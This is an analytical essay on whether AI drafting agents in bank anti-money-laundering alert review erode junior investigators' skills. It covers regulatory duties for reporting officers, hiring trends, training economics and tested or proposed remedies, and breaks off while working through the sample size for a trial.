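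Even a weak check might reveal a new method if reviewers tend to miss different things. Suppose 100 accounts use the method and the agent recommends closing every alert. If each reviewer independently had a one in five chance of noticing, somebody almost certainly would, and one good catch could be enough for the bank to correct the agent. But a catch rate of one in five could also mean that the reviewers all recognise the same fifth of error types and always miss the rest. The chance of anyone spotting the new method would then be 20 per cent, however many accounts used it. Reviewers who learned the job from the same agent's drafts are probably closer to this second situation.

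Sharing one agent creates a similar problem. Analysts working alone tend to make different mistakes, but a shared agent can repeat the same mistake for every similar customer, and a launderer who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly. Having a second AI model check the first may not solve this. In L1 AML Bench, all 14 models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases. If their failures had been independent and the cases equally hard, one would expect all 14 to fail only about one case. Some of the 24 may have been very difficult or had strict documentation requirements, but different models do seem to fail on the same cases.

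A bank that discovered the problem couldn't fix it quickly. In the catch-rate model, a reviewer who had fallen to 0.2 would need nearly two years of entirely unaided work to get back to 0.6. As Gan and Gan point out, training that starts after a failure can't protect the decisions made before it takes effect.

Practised investigators would not necessarily do better against a new method. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that experts over-rely on AI too, especially on work slightly outside their expertise. An unfamiliar laundering scheme would be that kind of work. But an investigator who has worked on many ordinary businesses can notice an odd account without knowing the scheme behind it.

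## Where future senior investigators and reporting officers will come from

A bank whose juniors no longer learn to investigate could hire experienced investigators from other employers, if those employers still train some. The supply of investigators matters most for the MLRO's post, because a British bank must fill it no matter how many alerts its AI agent handles.

### The usual route, and the others

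A typical career starts with reviewing alerts. After a few years, a good analyst moves on to escalated cases, and later leads a team or deputises for the MLRO. Becoming an MLRO at a large bank probably takes ten years or more, but the rules set no minimum and nobody seems to publish reliable averages.

*SMF17 MLRO*, a guide from the recruitment firm FD Capital to becoming a money laundering reporting officer (SMF17 is the regulator's code for the post), lists the experience that credible candidates have: checking customers' backgrounds, handling alerts, screening payments against sanctions lists, working on SARs and assessing the risks of a whole firm. The guide describes progression at banks as slow, and a first appointment as often easier to get at a payments or cryptocurrency firm.

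Professional bodies such as ACAMS and the International Compliance Association award qualifications in financial crime, and most successful applicants have completed relevant training before they apply. A certificate shows that someone knows the rules and the common laundering methods, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a detail such as the tile importer's missing rent.

According to FD Capital, employers test judgment in interviews by asking how a candidate decided what to do with a borderline report, or resisted pressure to keep a profitable but risky customer. They prefer to hear about real decisions rather than process. A candidate who has spent five years approving drafts has made thousands of decisions but may struggle to explain how she reached them.

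Banks also recruit former police officers, lawyers and auditors. Police investigators often know how their cases turned out, unlike most bank analysts. But they usually dealt with people already under suspicion, so they may have little sense of what an innocent importer's account looks like. Lawyers know what counts as suspicion and auditors can read a company's books, but FD Capital's guide ranks depth in financial crime above experience in neighbouring fields. These routes can supply some senior people, but not enough for the whole industry. Audit firms have the same worry about how their own juniors will learn, and a police force loses an investigator whenever a bank hires one.

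### What the law requires of them

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must approve a money laundering reporting officer (MLRO) before they take up the post. The FCA's rulebook (*SYSC 6.3 Financial crime*) requires the firm to give the MLRO enough authority, independence, resources and information to oversee its controls. The FCA also considers whether a firm has followed guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, a body of financial trade associations. Under that guidance, MLROs keep ultimate responsibility for any oversight they delegate (JMLSG, 2026). A stand-in can cover for an absent MLRO for up to 12 weeks in a year without FCA approval, so a firm can't leave the post empty for long.

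The competence standard for MLROs is general. *UK provides compliance officer competency guidance* reproduces the FCA's view that they need skills and knowledge, gained through training and experience, that are appropriate to the firm's size and its risk of harm.

The criminal law is more exact. According to FD Capital's *MLRO*, the MLRO is normally also the firm's nominated officer under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, who receives staff's suspicions and decides whether to report them. Under section 331 of the Act, a nominated officer who receives such a suspicion, and who knows or suspects that someone is laundering money or has reasonable grounds to, commits an offence by failing to report it promptly. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that suspecting something means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility of it,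 and that vague unease is not enough.

The words "reasonable grounds" mean that an MLRO can commit the offence without suspecting anything. If he missed reasonable grounds for suspicion in the importer's file, his sincerity would not protect him. He must also weigh each internal report against other relevant information the firm holds, so relying on an agent's summary alone would be risky.

Section 330 creates a similar offence for other staff, but gives a defence to an employee who suspected nothing and whose employer hadn't provided the required training. The nominated officer has no such defence, but section 331 covers only what reaches him through an internal report. When a junior analyst wrongly approves a draft that closes an alert, the nominated officer may never hear of the customer or get the chance to judge the case himself.

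EU Regulation 2024/1624 applies from 10 July 2027. It requires a bank to appoint a compliance officer with sufficient standing, who runs the controls from day to day and reports suspicions to the financial intelligence unit. The bank must also assess whether staff who do this work have the skills, knowledge and expertise to do it well.

Article 76 of the regulation lets banks use AI in decisions about customers, but requires "meaningful human intervention" when they accept, refuse or keep a customer, or change how closely they check one. The article doesn't expressly list closing an alert, and it doesn't define "meaningful". A supervisor could reasonably argue that approval by someone who can't tell a good draft from a bad one isn't meaningful intervention, which would make unaided skill an indirect legal requirement.

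American law requires each bank to have an anti-money-laundering programme with a designated compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Moody's *Managing team size to include AI Coworkers* cites the federal examiners' manual, under which the officer's resources may include adequate staff with skills suited to the bank's risks. It also says American regulators have given little guidance on AI in this work. FinCEN proposed new programme rules in 2026, which would bind banks only once finalised.

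None of these rules requires anyone at a bank to investigate cases without AI, and an MLRO could keep their approval for years without opening a customer's statement. Airline pilots, by contrast, have to make three landings every 90 days. In Hong Kong, the HKMA expects banks to be able to explain how they manage over-reliance on AI, but lets them choose the method.

### What banks have done to their teams

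WorkFusion, which sells AI agents to banks, expects financial crime teams to become flatter, with fewer first-level analysts. According to FinTech Global's *How AI is reshaping financial crime compliance work*, the company thinks the entry-level jobs that used to supply future investigators are becoming obsolete. But Alex Feldman of Moody's says banks often stress to regulators that they don't intend AI to replace staff or cut headcount.

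Both accounts could be accurate, because a bank can keep all its investigators and still stop recruiting juniors. Moody's also suggests that regulators may want to see sustained results before a bank changes its staffing, so any cuts may come some time after the bank adopts the technology.

No bank appears to have published figures for 2025 or 2026 on how many financial crime jobs it cut, or how many juniors it chose not to hire, because of AI. A fall in headcount alone is weak evidence of AI's effect, because headcount also falls for other reasons. After a regulator finds failings, banks often hire temporary staff for remediation, which means rechecking customers and past alerts, and let them go when the work ends. Banks also move alert work to contractors in cheaper places.

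A hypothetical bank had 1,000 investigators in 2024 and has 450 in 2026. If 300 of the lost jobs were on a remediation project that has finished, and 200 went to a contractor, agents can explain at most 50 of the 550 lost jobs, though a newspaper could easily attribute all 550 to AI.

These causes also have different effects on training. Outsourced alert work still trains someone, although a contractor's analyst may have no route into the bank's senior team. When an agent does the work, nobody gets the practice. To separate the causes, an outsider would need to know how many people started first-level work each year, including at contractors, and how many alerts each person closed.

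### Junior hiring in the wider economy

Better figures exist for young workers in general. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and divides occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025.

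In the same records, total employment rose by about 6 per cent, and experienced workers in exposed occupations did about as well as those elsewhere. The gap among young workers arose because employers hired fewer of them into exposed occupations. Those already there were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than young workers elsewhere. If banks have also hired fewer first-level analysts, a team could look normal for years while almost nobody joined it.

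AI may not be the cause. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), and the growth of remote work is another possible cause. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth, before and after Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for other explanations. The columns use two overlapping samples of firms.

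| Allowing for | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All of these together | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Education is the stronger alternative explanation. Once the economists control for all three factors, neither estimate is statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval around the 8.0-point estimate runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a lead of about 3, so the data are compatible with the whole gap or with none.

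The education result is ambiguous. Graduate occupations may be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be especially good at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

Youth employment fell most in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, which also fits AI better than the rival explanations. A drafting agent that writes the narrative for approval would count as automation. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the findings, adds that employment rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. An investigator's sense of what is normal for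 an importer is largely tacit. Demand for experienced people may therefore rise while employers hire fewer of the beginners who could become experienced. The data don't single out financial crime staff, though, and the economists call their findings descriptive, not causal.

### Who pays for the training

Even a bank that foresees a shortage may not want to pay to prevent it. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to pay for skills that are useful to its competitors, since they can hire the person afterwards. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that professional firms got round this by having juniors do routine work that was worth something while they learned, so the firm recovered its costs before they could leave. An American law firm, for example, could bill a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to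 $600 an hour.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a junior analyst costs a bank £40,000 a year and takes up £10,000 of senior colleagues' time, while a contractor would charge £45,000 to handle the same alerts. The bank loses £5,000 a year on her, or £15,000 over three years of training. If she is then worth £70,000 a year and the bank pays her £62,000, it recovers the money in about two years.

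If an agent can do the same alerts for £15,000, the bank loses £35,000 a year while she trains, or £105,000 in total. The bank would need her to stay for another 13 years to recover that, and a rival that spent nothing on training could offer her £66,000 at any point in that time. She could accept lower pay while she trains, but to bring the bank's annual loss back down to £5,000 she would have to work for £10,000 a year, which is well below the British minimum wage for a full-time job.

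These figures probably overstate the threat to hiring, because most banks still want a person to approve each draft. A junior who approves drafts all day may be very productive, but the bank then loses more output when she practises without the agent. If she can work through one alert an hour alone or five with the agent, each hour of unaided work means four fewer alerts completed. Before banks used agents, juniors practised by doing their normal work, so practice didn't reduce output. A bank may therefore keep hiring juniors without training them to investigate.

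### When an apprenticeship stops paying

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model a senior who trains a junior in return for work. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the two main assumptions are that the junior can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. The senior therefore draws the training out to get more work from the junior.

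AI has two effects in this model. It does the simplest work at almost no cost, so a junior has to know more before she is useful. It can also make a fully trained person more productive, so there is more to learn and more to gain from learning it. To see which effect is stronger, Garicano and Rayo divide the output of a fully trained person by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the career unviable.

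A simplified version shows why e appears. Suppose a trainee works unpaid, can leave at any time, and would then earn what her knowledge is worth. Full knowledge is worth X a year, training lasts T years, and everyone discounts the future at a rate r. To stop her leaving early, the senior must hold back enough knowledge that what she knows at the start is worth no more than X·e^(−rT) a year. The work the senior gets from her over the training is then worth X·T·e^(−rT). This is greatest when T = 1/r, in which case she starts with knowledge worth X/e, or about 37 per cent of full knowledge.

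With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the senior's preferred training lasts ten years. If AI can do everything someone with two-thirds of full knowledge can do, a trainee below that level has nothing to offer. The senior has to teach her the first two-thirds without return, or hire someone who already has it. The part of the training that brings the senior a return shrinks to about four years, and the senior gains about a quarter less. If AI reaches nine-tenths, that part lasts about one year and the senior gains about three-quarters less. Any fixed cost of taking on a trainee could then make training her not worthwhile.

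The model suits a law partnership better than a bank. A partner profits from an associate's work, but a senior investigator gets nothing extra when a junior clears alerts, and banks pay their trainees. The ratio would also be hard to calculate. If a bank measures output by cases closed, an agent that decides in seconds closes more than anyone and the ratio is tiny. If it measures money laundering correctly identified, an MLRO may be worth many times as much as a beginner, but banks seldom find out which identifications were correct.

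Garicano and Rayo model one senior and one junior. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025, revised 2026) models who learns from whom across a whole economy. In his model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert who produces needs several novices, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against their future earnings, so they can pay for a good mentor only by working, and wages can't fall below zero.

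When machines take over more of the novices' tasks, output rises immediately, but the best experts then need fewer novices. The other novices work for weaker experts, learn less, and later pass on less. In Ide's numerical example, output starts about 68 per cent higher than it would have been without the extra automation, but it grows more slowly and is slightly lower after three periods. His discount factor suggests that each period is about ten years. The numbers are only illustrative, but the lag matters because managers who saved money on training would probably have retired before the loss appeared.

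Even after the extra automation, every novice in this model has a job and gets full practice, so the damage comes entirely from worse mentors. The equivalent in a bank would be an excellent investigator who used to train four juniors and now trains one, while the other three learn at firms with weaker teams. The model leaves out never-skilling, where juniors approve drafts and so never learn to investigate, which would be an additional loss.

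Ide's result can reverse if automation saves experts enough supervision time. The best experts can then take on more work and more novices, so knowledge spreads faster. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, though he admits there is little direct evidence on whether juniors are moving to weaker mentors.

He does cite evidence that mentors matter. At one large American company, young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other companies were also more likely to poach them, which is the problem Becker described.

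Outside money could close some of the gap. Kellogg Insight mentions grants, loans and contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for a time after they qualify. Garicano suggests that competitors could share the cost of training, and points to a Singaporean scheme that refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs for certified training. Banks have some reason to share the cost, since a launderer whom one bank misses sends money on to others, though each would still prefer its competitors to pay.

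### Fewer recruits on harder cases

Arguably, banks never needed so many beginners. If much first-level work consisted of copying records, a bank could have the agent copy them, hire a few people with good judgment and give those recruits difficult cases in their first year. WorkFusion recommends something close to this. In Kellogg Insight, Rayo describes a similar future in which juniors start on more advanced work and eventually become more productive than today's experts.

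Small groups of juniors would get better teaching. If a bank's senior investigators can spare 12 hours a week between them, 40 juniors get 18 minutes each and eight juniors get an hour and a half. Feedback is scarce in this work, so the extra time could make more difference than hundreds of extra alerts. Juniors might also learn from people outside the investigation team. The HKMA expects banks to place more financial crime specialists in teams that deal with customers, where a recruit could find out how importers run their businesses.

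Whether this works depends on which tasks the agent takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on a job depends on whether the remaining tasks need more or less expertise than before. An analyst who no longer copies addresses but still has to find out why six senders share one has a more expert job. If the agent also chooses the enquiries and writes the conclusion, the analyst only has to approve the case. Someone with less expertise can do that, but doing it well requires no less expertise than before.

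Recruiting for judgment is difficult when the recruits have never worked a case. Employers judge MLRO candidates by the real decisions they have made, and a graduate has none to describe. Banks used to be able to hire many juniors and see who turned out to be good. Suppose that 20 of a bank's 40 juniors leave first-level work each year and three of them become senior investigators. If the bank had only eight juniors and four moved on each year, three of those four would have to succeed and stay to produce the same number. That may be possible with careful selection, but the bank would fall short if it chose one recruit badly and lost another to a competitor.

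The industry may also need fewer senior investigators, because agents are taking over part of their work. This argument is reasonable for Level 2 but less so for the MLRO, because each firm still needs one and an industry that trains fewer investigators will have fewer candidates.

Hard cases also may not go to juniors. The worked-example experiments suggest that beginners who get them too early may learn little, and a manager with a complicated cross-border case has good reason to give it to the most experienced person available. A bank that claims to give juniors fewer but better cases should be able to say how many escalated cases its second-year recruits have investigated themselves.

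## Ways to preserve skill, and how to test them

Most proposed remedies return some of the agent's work to the analyst. They differ in how much they return and in whether she gets feedback on how well she did it. Researchers have tested a few on students and online volunteers, but apparently none on bank investigators.

### Cases worked without the agent

The simplest remedy is to switch the agent off for some cases. The analyst gets the tile importer's alert without a draft, then collects the records, chooses the checks and writes the narrative herself.

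Doctors have proposed much the same thing in letters about the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Levartovsky and Kopylov want training programmes to hold regular AI-off sessions, formally assess trainees' competence and teach them separately about the growths hardest to see. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. They say AI-off practice could happen during routine work or in simulation. None of the letters reports a trial of these ideas.

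*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study of how people solve problems with AI, similarly recommends alternating between assisted and unassisted work, with a short review after each task, but doesn't test this. It also cites research by the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who argued that practice has to include feedback. An analyst who works ten alerts by hand but gets no feedback on them is no better off than first-level staff were before AI agents arrived.

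A bank could give analysts some feedback on the cases they draft themselves by having the agent draft the same case and hiding its version until the analyst has finished. If the two drafts disagree, a senior investigator would review the file. The bank would also find some of the agent's mistakes this way.

An analyst who works 150 hours a month can review 300 drafts at 30 minutes each. If she works ten cases by hand at three hours each, she has 120 hours left for 240 drafts. Her output falls from 300 cases to 250, or about 17 per cent, and her practice share is 20 per cent of her hours. The table gives the catch rate at which she would eventually settle in the illustrative model described earlier, under two assumptions about how much she learns from an hour of review.

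| Cases by hand each month | Total cases | Fall in output | Catch rate if review teaches nothing (r = 0) | Catch rate if it teaches a fifth as much as unaided work (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | None | 0 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 275 | 8% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 250 | 17% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 225 | 25% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 175 | 42% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Ten cases a month seems worthwhile if investigators learn nothing from AI drafts, but less clearly so if they learn a little. The table's parameters are invented, so a bank can't use it to choose the number of cases.

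The loss of output is smaller where the agent saves less time. The Tribune reports McKinsey's claim that agents could reduce the human effort in these investigations by 30 to 50 per cent. If analysts then spent a fifth of their hours working unaided, the bank would still save about 26 to 44 per cent of that effort. Even if agents saved somewhat less than McKinsey claims, this unaided practice would use up only a small part of the saving.

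A manager with a backlog will be tempted to cancel the ten cases first, because doing so causes no visible problems. Analysts who can choose their own cases may pick easy ones, so the bank should select the cases at random and add some difficult ones.

### Writing a finding before seeing the draft

A bank could instead hide the draft until the analyst has looked at the records and written a sentence or two, such as "Turnover nine times the declared figure, no rent or payroll, escalate." She then compares her note with the agent's draft. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept an answer.

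*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested 130 people on two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. One group had no AI and got 33 per cent right. Another could consult ChatGPT from the start and got 49 per cent right. A third group was invited to answer alone first, and could then consult ChatGPT and answer again. It got 38 per cent right on the first attempt and 67 per cent on the second.

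The decide-first group also consulted ChatGPT about twice as often, averaging 1.33 prompts per person against 0.63. ChatGPT's replies were always correct, so part of the improvement may have come from asking more. An analyst already receives a draft on every case, so she wouldn't benefit in that way. The experiment also couldn't show whether people who decide first are better at rejecting wrong advice, and it didn't test what participants could do later without AI.

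Other results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Judging that risk seems closer to an investigator's work than solving a puzzle does, because the signs are weak and the outcome is uncertain. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing steps can worsen automation bias or tire doctors with constant alerts.

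Letting analysts choose when to read the source material probably wouldn't work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes 12 people who used an AI writing assistant and could read things in any order. Seven opened the source material only after seeing the AI's plan and draft.

If writing a first finding before seeing the draft adds ten minutes to every case, the analyst's output falls from 300 cases to 225, a bigger loss than from working ten cases by hand. Requiring a first finding on a random quarter of drafts would reduce output by about 8 per cent. The most likely failure is that she types "no concerns" every time to make the draft appear. She may also become attached to her first answer and read the draft for reasons to keep that answer.

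### An agent that asks questions or gives hints

An agent could collect the records without drawing a conclusion. For the tile importer, it might show the analyst the payments and ask what a business of that size ought to be spending money on. If she got stuck, it could point out that six of the senders share an address and let her work out why. The agent would do the copying, but she would still have to form explanations and choose between them.

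*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that presents evidence bearing on different hypotheses. Recommendations changed how much evidence people thought was enough. People who received only the evidence kept roughly the same threshold as people working without AI. This matters in financial crime because the law requires the investigator's own suspicion. However, an analyst who started with the wrong threshold would keep it.

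The best evidence on learning still comes from the Turkish school trial, where a tutor that gave hints removed most of the harm but didn't clearly improve on working without AI. Wu and colleagues suggest that designers encourage a first attempt, delay help or give only part of the answer, but their experiment varied only the price of help.

Hints can also make checking harder. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI showed part of its solution than when it gave no explanation, and less still when it showed the whole solution. A reader who can see the agent's full reasoning has more chances to find the faulty step. One compromise would be to give hints to analysts in training and full drafts with reasoning to those who have passed a test.

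If the assistant withheld answers, the bank would lose much of the time it expected to save on narratives and decisions. According to research cited in *Designing Against Deskilling*, withholding answers can also discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent, and some users get round the restriction when an unrestricted assistant is available. Analysts with full queues would have a strong incentive to do the same.

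### A trial of feedback about AI use

*Designing Against Deskilling*, a study by researchers at LMU Munich, tried to change how people use AI without restricting it. In August 2026, it recruited 720 adults in the UK to practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more without AI. The analysis covered the 704 who finished and passed an honesty check. The AI assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem, and those with the assistant knew they would not have it in the test.

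Some participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. After each problem, a language model described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their own understanding on the next problems. A chart placed the work on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback never included an instruction to ask for less help.

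The trial also tested a points reward. A correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had used no AI or had asked it only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
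| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The researchers compared the two groups that received feedback with the two AI groups that didn't. Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem (odds ratio 1.51). The groups with feedback scored about 66 per cent on the test, compared with 60 per cent for those without.

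The evidence for both effects is borderline. The researchers had announced in advance that they would use one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and these gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. The usual two-sided tests would give about 0.05 and 0.06. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for asking and from 0.98 to 2.33 for the test, so each just reaches 1, which would mean no effect.

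People who received feedback also did no better than people who had practised without AI. At most, the feedback could have prevented a loss of skill, and it is uncertain whether there was a loss in this trial, because the AI-only group did not score significantly below the group with no AI. Fewer than 40 per cent of the AI-only group ever requested a full answer, and the researchers suggest that having to request one put people off.

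Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. Similar shares of the feedback group and the AI-only group asked for at least one. But after asking for one, people in the AI-only group asked again on the next problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in the feedback group. The reward made people consult the assistant less often but didn't significantly change their requests for full answers or their test scores. A bank that paid analysts to use the agent less might get the same result.

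The method is inexpensive because software can write the messages, but it is less clear how an analyst would use them. Participants could decide how much of each problem to hand over, whereas an analyst gets a finished draft from the agent whether she wants it or not. Telling her that she approved 280 drafts last month and opened the source records for 30 of them would be useful only if she had time to open more. She might also start opening records just to improve the figure. The test came immediately after ten practice problems, so it is unknown whether the benefit lasts a week.

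### Simulated cases, discussion and rotation

A simulated case is a file on an invented customer, written by people who know the answer. The analyst investigates it as she would a real case and learns the same day what she missed, which almost never happens in live work. A simulation can also include a scheme that she might otherwise see once in ten years.

No study seems to have tested whether simulated laundering cases improve investigators' judgment. The closest evidence is from pilots, who may keep up mainly the skills their simulator sessions cover. Most of the work is in writing good case files. If one file takes a senior investigator two days and 40 analysts use it, that is less than half an hour of senior time per analyst.

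Simulations teach only the laundering methods their writers have thought of, and the clues tend to be tidier than real ones. Most of the invented customers should be innocent people with odd-looking accounts, because analysts who see mostly guilty ones will learn to suspect everyone. A language model could produce hundreds of case files cheaply, but if the same model runs the agent, the files may leave out whatever the agent tends to overlook.

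In a case discussion, an analyst presents a file to a senior investigator and a few colleagues and defends her decision before she hears theirs. They would learn fairly quickly whether she can explain why nine senders count as trade customers. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 80 teams of medical students who diagnosed simulated patients. Their teachers rated the students' diagnostic accuracy at 23 to 74 per cent, while the students' confidence ranged from 71 to 86 per cent. Discussion within the team narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but didn't close it. The study concerns how well people judge themselves and offers little evidence on whether discussion makes them better investigators.

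Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, argue that some professional judgment is tacit and that learners must acquire it from people, so they would keep such tasks for human mentors. Their paper is theoretical, but discussion with a senior takes little enough time to be worth trying. An hour a week is about 3 per cent of an analyst's time, or about nine drafts a month. Discussion works less well if the senior does all the talking, and it will stop working if the seniors themselves learned the job from AI drafts.

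Rotation would send a junior analyst to the Level 2 team for, say, three months in her second year, to investigate escalated cases under supervision. There seems to be no study of this either. The bank would lose an eighth of her first-level output over the two years, as well as her supervisor's time. She would learn most if she had already handled enough ordinary customers to know what is unusual. The Level 2 team might also use an agent, in which case she would spend the three months approving its drafts instead of investigating.

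### What banks and supervisors have adopted

No bank or supervisor appears to have announced that it requires any of these measures for investigators who work with drafting agents. Banks may be using some of them without saying so, since case discussions and training files are common. The trade press was still presenting the problem as unsolved in August 2026. Crosman (2026), in *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?*, reports that Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, thinks companies need to find new ways to combine apprenticeship with AI.

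*Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities* is an undated essay by five master's students at the London School of Economics about AI in public bodies, especially central banks. The students discussed some of their ideas with a small group of staff at the Bank of England, which supervises banks, as part of a wider exercise on future skills. The students don't claim in the essay that the Bank adopted any of these ideas.

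The students recommend that staff engage with a problem before they see the AI's output, and that they do exercises comparing their own work with an AI-assisted version. Whole teams would audit their skills together, because individuals may not notice their own decline. Junior staff would get direct practice, while senior staff would concentrate on staying rigorous reviewers. The institution would keep an up-to-date record of which tasks it has delegated to AI and which skills that puts at risk. The essay says that few public bodies seem to monitor whether their staff's existing skills are fading. The proposals are sensible, but they rest on the wider literature, and the students report no test of them.

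Supervisors' rules on AI mostly concern things other than preserving investigators' skill. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026, and the requirements on capability take effect in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Under the earlier draft, people who develop and deploy AI were expected to have adequate skills and training, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. It is unclear whether that would cover an analyst who approves AI-drafted cases, let alone her ability to work without AI drafts.

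The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, looked at how a sample of banks use AI. Its *Supervision Newsletter* reports that the banks said people oversee high-risk decisions and real-time fraud alerts. Having a person present doesn't show what that person could do without AI. The JFSC's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026), from the island's financial regulator, includes a scenario in which an outside AI service fails. A bank that plans for such a failure has a practical reason to find out how its staff would cope. According to Karataev, three US bank regulators said in April 2026 that their updated guidance on model risk does not apply to generative AI.

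### Why confidence and speed can't replace a test

Asking analysts how confident they are, or measuring how fast they approve drafts, would not show a bank whether they can investigate, though either would be much cheaper than testing their skill directly.

People are poor judges of their own skill, and beginners may be especially poor. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which 95 to 98 per cent of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with virtual patients. AI seems to make this worse. Tsim and Gutoreva report that, in recent research, people who rely more on AI tend to detect fewer of its errors but remain just as confident. In one study they cite, people who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately, so a course on AI may not help. Feedback in the Munich trial apparently improved participants' test scores without making them any better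 at predicting those scores.

Good results with AI assistance can also be a misleading measure of skill. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a game scored by how many of 64 discs a player holds at the end. Players with an AI assistant averaged 27 discs, compared with 22 for players without one, and rated their own performance higher. When they later played without the assistant, they had no reliable advantage. Those who had done better with it tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31), perhaps because weaker players had relied on it more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that work records produced with AI can hide differences in skill that appear only when people have to perform without it.

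Approval speed alone is an ambiguous sign of skill. An analyst might approve a draft in four minutes because she has seen fifty tile importers and knows where to look, or because she has stopped reading. A slow approval might mean careful checking, confusion or a phone call. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned. The study was observational, but it gives reason not to treat speed as a sign of competence. Approvals too fast to allow for the necessary checks, such as twenty seconds for a draft with nine addresses, are still worth investigating.

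### A test a bank could run

A bank could test whether reviewing AI drafts prevents juniors from learning by randomly dividing its new analysts into two groups. One group reviews drafts from the first day. The other works cases unaided for six months and then moves to drafts. After 6, 12 and 24 months, the bank tests both groups on cases and drafts for which it already knows the correct answers. The analysts investigate the cases without the agent and review the drafts, some of which are wrong.

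Unaided cases test an analyst's skill, but AI drafts with planted errors also test her attention, so they should be mixed with sound drafts in her ordinary queue. Airport security software does something similar when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If an analyst can identify a shell company unaided but approves a draft that calls it an importer, her problem is automation bias. If she fails at both, she probably never learned what to look for. The test should also count how many sound drafts she rejects.

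Suppose the bank wants to be able to detect a difference between a catch rate of 60 per cent in one group and 45 per cent in the other. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If every reading of a wrong draft were independent, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170 readings.

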